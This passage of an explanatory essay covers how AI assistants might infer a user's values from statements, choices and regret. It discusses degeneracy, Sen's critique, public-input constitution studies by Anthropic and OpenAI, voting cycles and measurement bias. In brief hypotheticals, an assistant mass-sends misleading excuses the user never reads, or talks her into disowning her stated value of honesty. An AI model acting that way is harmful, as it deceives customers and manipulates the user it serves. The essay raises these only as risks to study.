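- **Owen:** calm 2, fear 0, honesty 1. He sends it too, because 2 is more than 1.

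Nora and Owen behave identically, although Nora cares eight times as much about honesty. If the manager left, only Nora would tell the truth. Many different goals can explain the same behaviour, a problem Gabriel calls degeneracy, using a term from machine learning research. To choose between these goals, an AI system needs assumptions about how rational people are, and those assumptions are controversial.

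Sen spent decades criticising the inference of preferences from choices, starting with *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in the theory he attacked, economists start from choices and treat a preference ordering as only a formal description of them. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's aims or social norms.

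Amartya Sen's well-known example is a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. Her choices alone suggest that she prefers no apple to an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second. They make sense once we know that she likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one.

Gabriel's further objection applies even when an observer interprets choices correctly. People sometimes want things that harm them, as addicts do. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some want to hurt other people. People in bad circumstances may also adapt by wanting less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise warns that clicking on a link needn't benefit people or reflect their values. Adaptation can also distort stated values. After ten years under a manager who punishes bad news, Nora might rate honesty lower than she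 used to, and both records would then reflect the manager's influence.

### When an assistant changes the situation

In everyday life, people can often use statements, choices and regret interchangeably as signs of what someone values. Someone who cares about honesty usually says so, mostly tells the truth and feels bad after lying. People are also good at recognising when one of these signs is unreliable. For example, they don't expect full candour from a defendant in court. But this judgment is hard to turn into a rule that a program could apply, and people disagree about many cases.

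An AI assistant can create situations in which these signs no longer agree. When Nora writes her own excuses, each one takes effort and causes a little discomfort, which probably limits how many she sends. An assistant could send thousands of personalised excuses that she never reads. Her questionnaire was about her own conduct, her old messages date from when lying took effort, and she can't regret a message she doesn't know about. Their past agreement doesn't show which of the three signs to trust when they conflict.

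More data from Nora's old life wouldn't help, because the developer needs an account of what makes something one of her values, and philosophers don't agree on one. Gabriel doubts that developers should wait for the true moral theory, or impose it if they found it, because reasonable people would still disagree. He suggests looking for principles that people with different values could accept as fair.

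Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard preferences as evidence of values and propose a more limited target, which is to align each AI system with standards that the people it affects negotiate for its role. On their account, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, recognises that their values may take priority over their immediate request, and avoids harming others. It could draft Nora a tactful message that is honest about the delay and let her decide whether to send it.

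The approach also takes the customer's interests into account. Gabriel describes a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be Nora or her customer might well accept tactful assistants, but would have little reason to accept ones that mislead customers about their orders.

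People can agree that an AI should be "a good assistant" and still disagree about what a good assistant would do in a particular case, so someone has to specify the standard. At present, AI companies write most of the detail.

### Asking the public for rules

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from what it describes as a growing consensus that developers shouldn't be the only people who decide how language models behave. In the paper's experiment, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles that a model is trained to follow.

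In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person, so a typical participant voted on only a small part of the list. The organisers removed unsuitable statements, which left 275, then merged similar ones and kept those with enough support in both opinion groups the software had identified.

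The public's constitution shared roughly half its concepts and values with the one Anthropic's staff wrote. It put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and tended to describe good behaviour rather than prohibit bad behaviour. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and maths tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions of a bias test, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls this difference clear but small. It also thinks using the same training prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

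On opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, the model trained on the public's rules generally answered less like the public than the model trained on the company's rules did. The rules people choose for an AI system are evidently different from their own opinions. A developer who scored both models against survey answers would have preferred the one trained on the company's rules, which the public hadn't helped to write.

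In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed model replies on subjective topics, ranking four replies to each prompt and explaining their rankings. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

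The 80% agreement is hard to interpret because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences. That training probably influenced how the model read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from what the model had already learned about what people generally like.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some for the next version of the Spec, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Its reviewers also considered risks that no participant had to think about, such as mass political persuasion. The company didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this kind of public input as a continuing investment, but the company still decides what to adopt.

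The two projects used different records. Anthropic asked people for rules, which are stated values. OpenAI inferred rules from people's rankings, which are closer to choices, and used their explanations to interpret the rankings. Neither project required much deliberation in the ordinary sense of hearing objections and reconsidering. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged replies without weighing the trade-offs between principles.

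Both projects also looked mainly for agreement, so they offer little guidance where people are divided. Anthropic's participants proposed that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support in both groups, so the constitution included neither.

Voting can't always settle such disputes, even when every record is perfect. Suppose three equally large groups rank three values like this:

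- **Group A:** honesty, kindness, loyalty
- **Group B:** kindness, loyalty, honesty
- **Group C:** loyalty, honesty, kindness

If two thirds of people put honesty above kindness, two thirds put kindness above loyalty, and two thirds put loyalty above honesty, the majority's ranking is circular. Gabriel notes that research since Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow has shown that every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates some mild condition of reasonableness. Someone therefore has to choose the rule, and that choice also needs a justification.

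### Comparing several values across several methods

Before combining records, a developer should check whether they measure the same thing. In 1959, Donald Campbell, the psychologist who defended LaPiere's hoteliers against the charge of inconsistency, and his colleague Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Here are invented results for honesty and kindness in a large group of people:

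| | Honesty, questionnaire | Kindness, questionnaire | Honesty, messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness, questionnaire | 0.50 | | |
| Honesty, messages | 0.20 | 0.00 | |
| Kindness, messages | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

People who rate themselves as honest also tend to rate themselves as kind (a correlation of 0.50), but their messages are only slightly more honest than other people's (0.20). If both methods worked well, the two measures of honesty would correlate strongly with each other, and more strongly than honesty does with kindness.

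A simple model helps to interpret the figures:

score = value + effect of the method + noise

If the effects of value, method and noise on a score are unrelated, the correlation between one value measured by two methods is the share of the variation that comes from the value, here 20%. The correlation between two values measured by one method is the share that comes from the method, here 50%. Noise accounts for the remaining 30%. If the two values correlated because honest people really are kinder, honesty on the questionnaire should also correlate with kindness in the messages, but that correlation is zero.

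Among the New Zealand students, the questionnaire and life-story measures of the same value had an average correlation of 0.12. On its own, that figure can't show whether the method or noise made the correlation so low. The comparison also can't detect exaggeration that everyone shares equally, and two methods can agree because they have a similar bias. People may try to look good both on a questionnaire and in public posts, so private messages would be a better check on the questionnaire.

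### Why averaging may not help

Averaging two records can cancel out some of their errors. In the hypothetical country where 50% of adults put fairness to strangers above personal success, the survey found 58% and the posts found 30%. Their average is 44%, which is 6 points too low but closer to the truth than either record.

That success depends on the directions of the errors. Suppose the second record were public pledges to charity, which overstate fairness by 12 points and give 62%. The average with the survey would be 60%, which is 10 points too high and worse than the survey alone. In general:

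bias of the average = (bias of first record + bias of second record) / 2

The average beats the better record only if the two biases have opposite signs and the larger is less than three times the smaller.

Weighting the records by their precision can make the combined estimate less accurate. Statisticians often weight estimates by one divided by their variance, which works well when the estimates are unbiased. The survey had a standard error of 1.6 points and the posts about 0.01, so the posts would get (1.6 / 0.01)², or about 25,600, times as much weight. The combined estimate would be almost exactly 30%, the figure with the larger bias. Giving the survey five sevenths of the weight would produce the true figure of 50%, but calculating that weight requires already knowing the true figure.

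Averaging makes even less sense when the records measure different things. Suppose Nora's questionnaire implies that she should be candid in 90% of awkward messages, but she is candid in 40%. An assistant that was candid in 65% would match neither her ideal nor her habits, and it couldn't use the average to decide which messages should be candid.

### Giving each record a different job

Gabriel prefers to combine the targets under principles. He cites John Stuart Mill's rule that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else, which limits personal choice. An assistant for Nora could work similarly. Publicly agreed standards would rule out serious deception of customers. Within those limits, her stated values would set the general aim, her messages would show how she likes to phrase things and which trade-offs she makes, and her request today would decide the rest.

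This order is itself a value judgement, and it could make the assistant overbearing. Nora may not want the assistant to use a questionnaire she filled in last year to stop her from telling a friend that the concert was lovely. The assistant could instead investigate conflicts between her records.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| She gave a flattering answer | She rates honesty lower when she believes nobody will see the answer |
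| Weakness | She regrets the excuses and wants help to stop |
| Habit | She changes the sentence as soon as someone points it out |
| Constraint | She tells the truth when it can't cost her anything |
| Another value matters more here | She defends the excuse after thinking about it |

The first explanation is a reason to trust the questionnaire less. Weakness, habit and constraint are reasons not to treat the messages as evidence of her values. If she defends the excuse, she has qualified her original statement, and the assistant should use the qualified statement.

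The simplest way to gather much of this evidence is to ask Nora, but the wording could affect her answer. An assistant that tells her she doesn't really care about honesty could talk her into agreeing, as may have happened to some of Yun and colleagues' participants. It would be safer to show her the questionnaire answer beside a few of her own messages and ask what she wants the assistant to do in cases like these.
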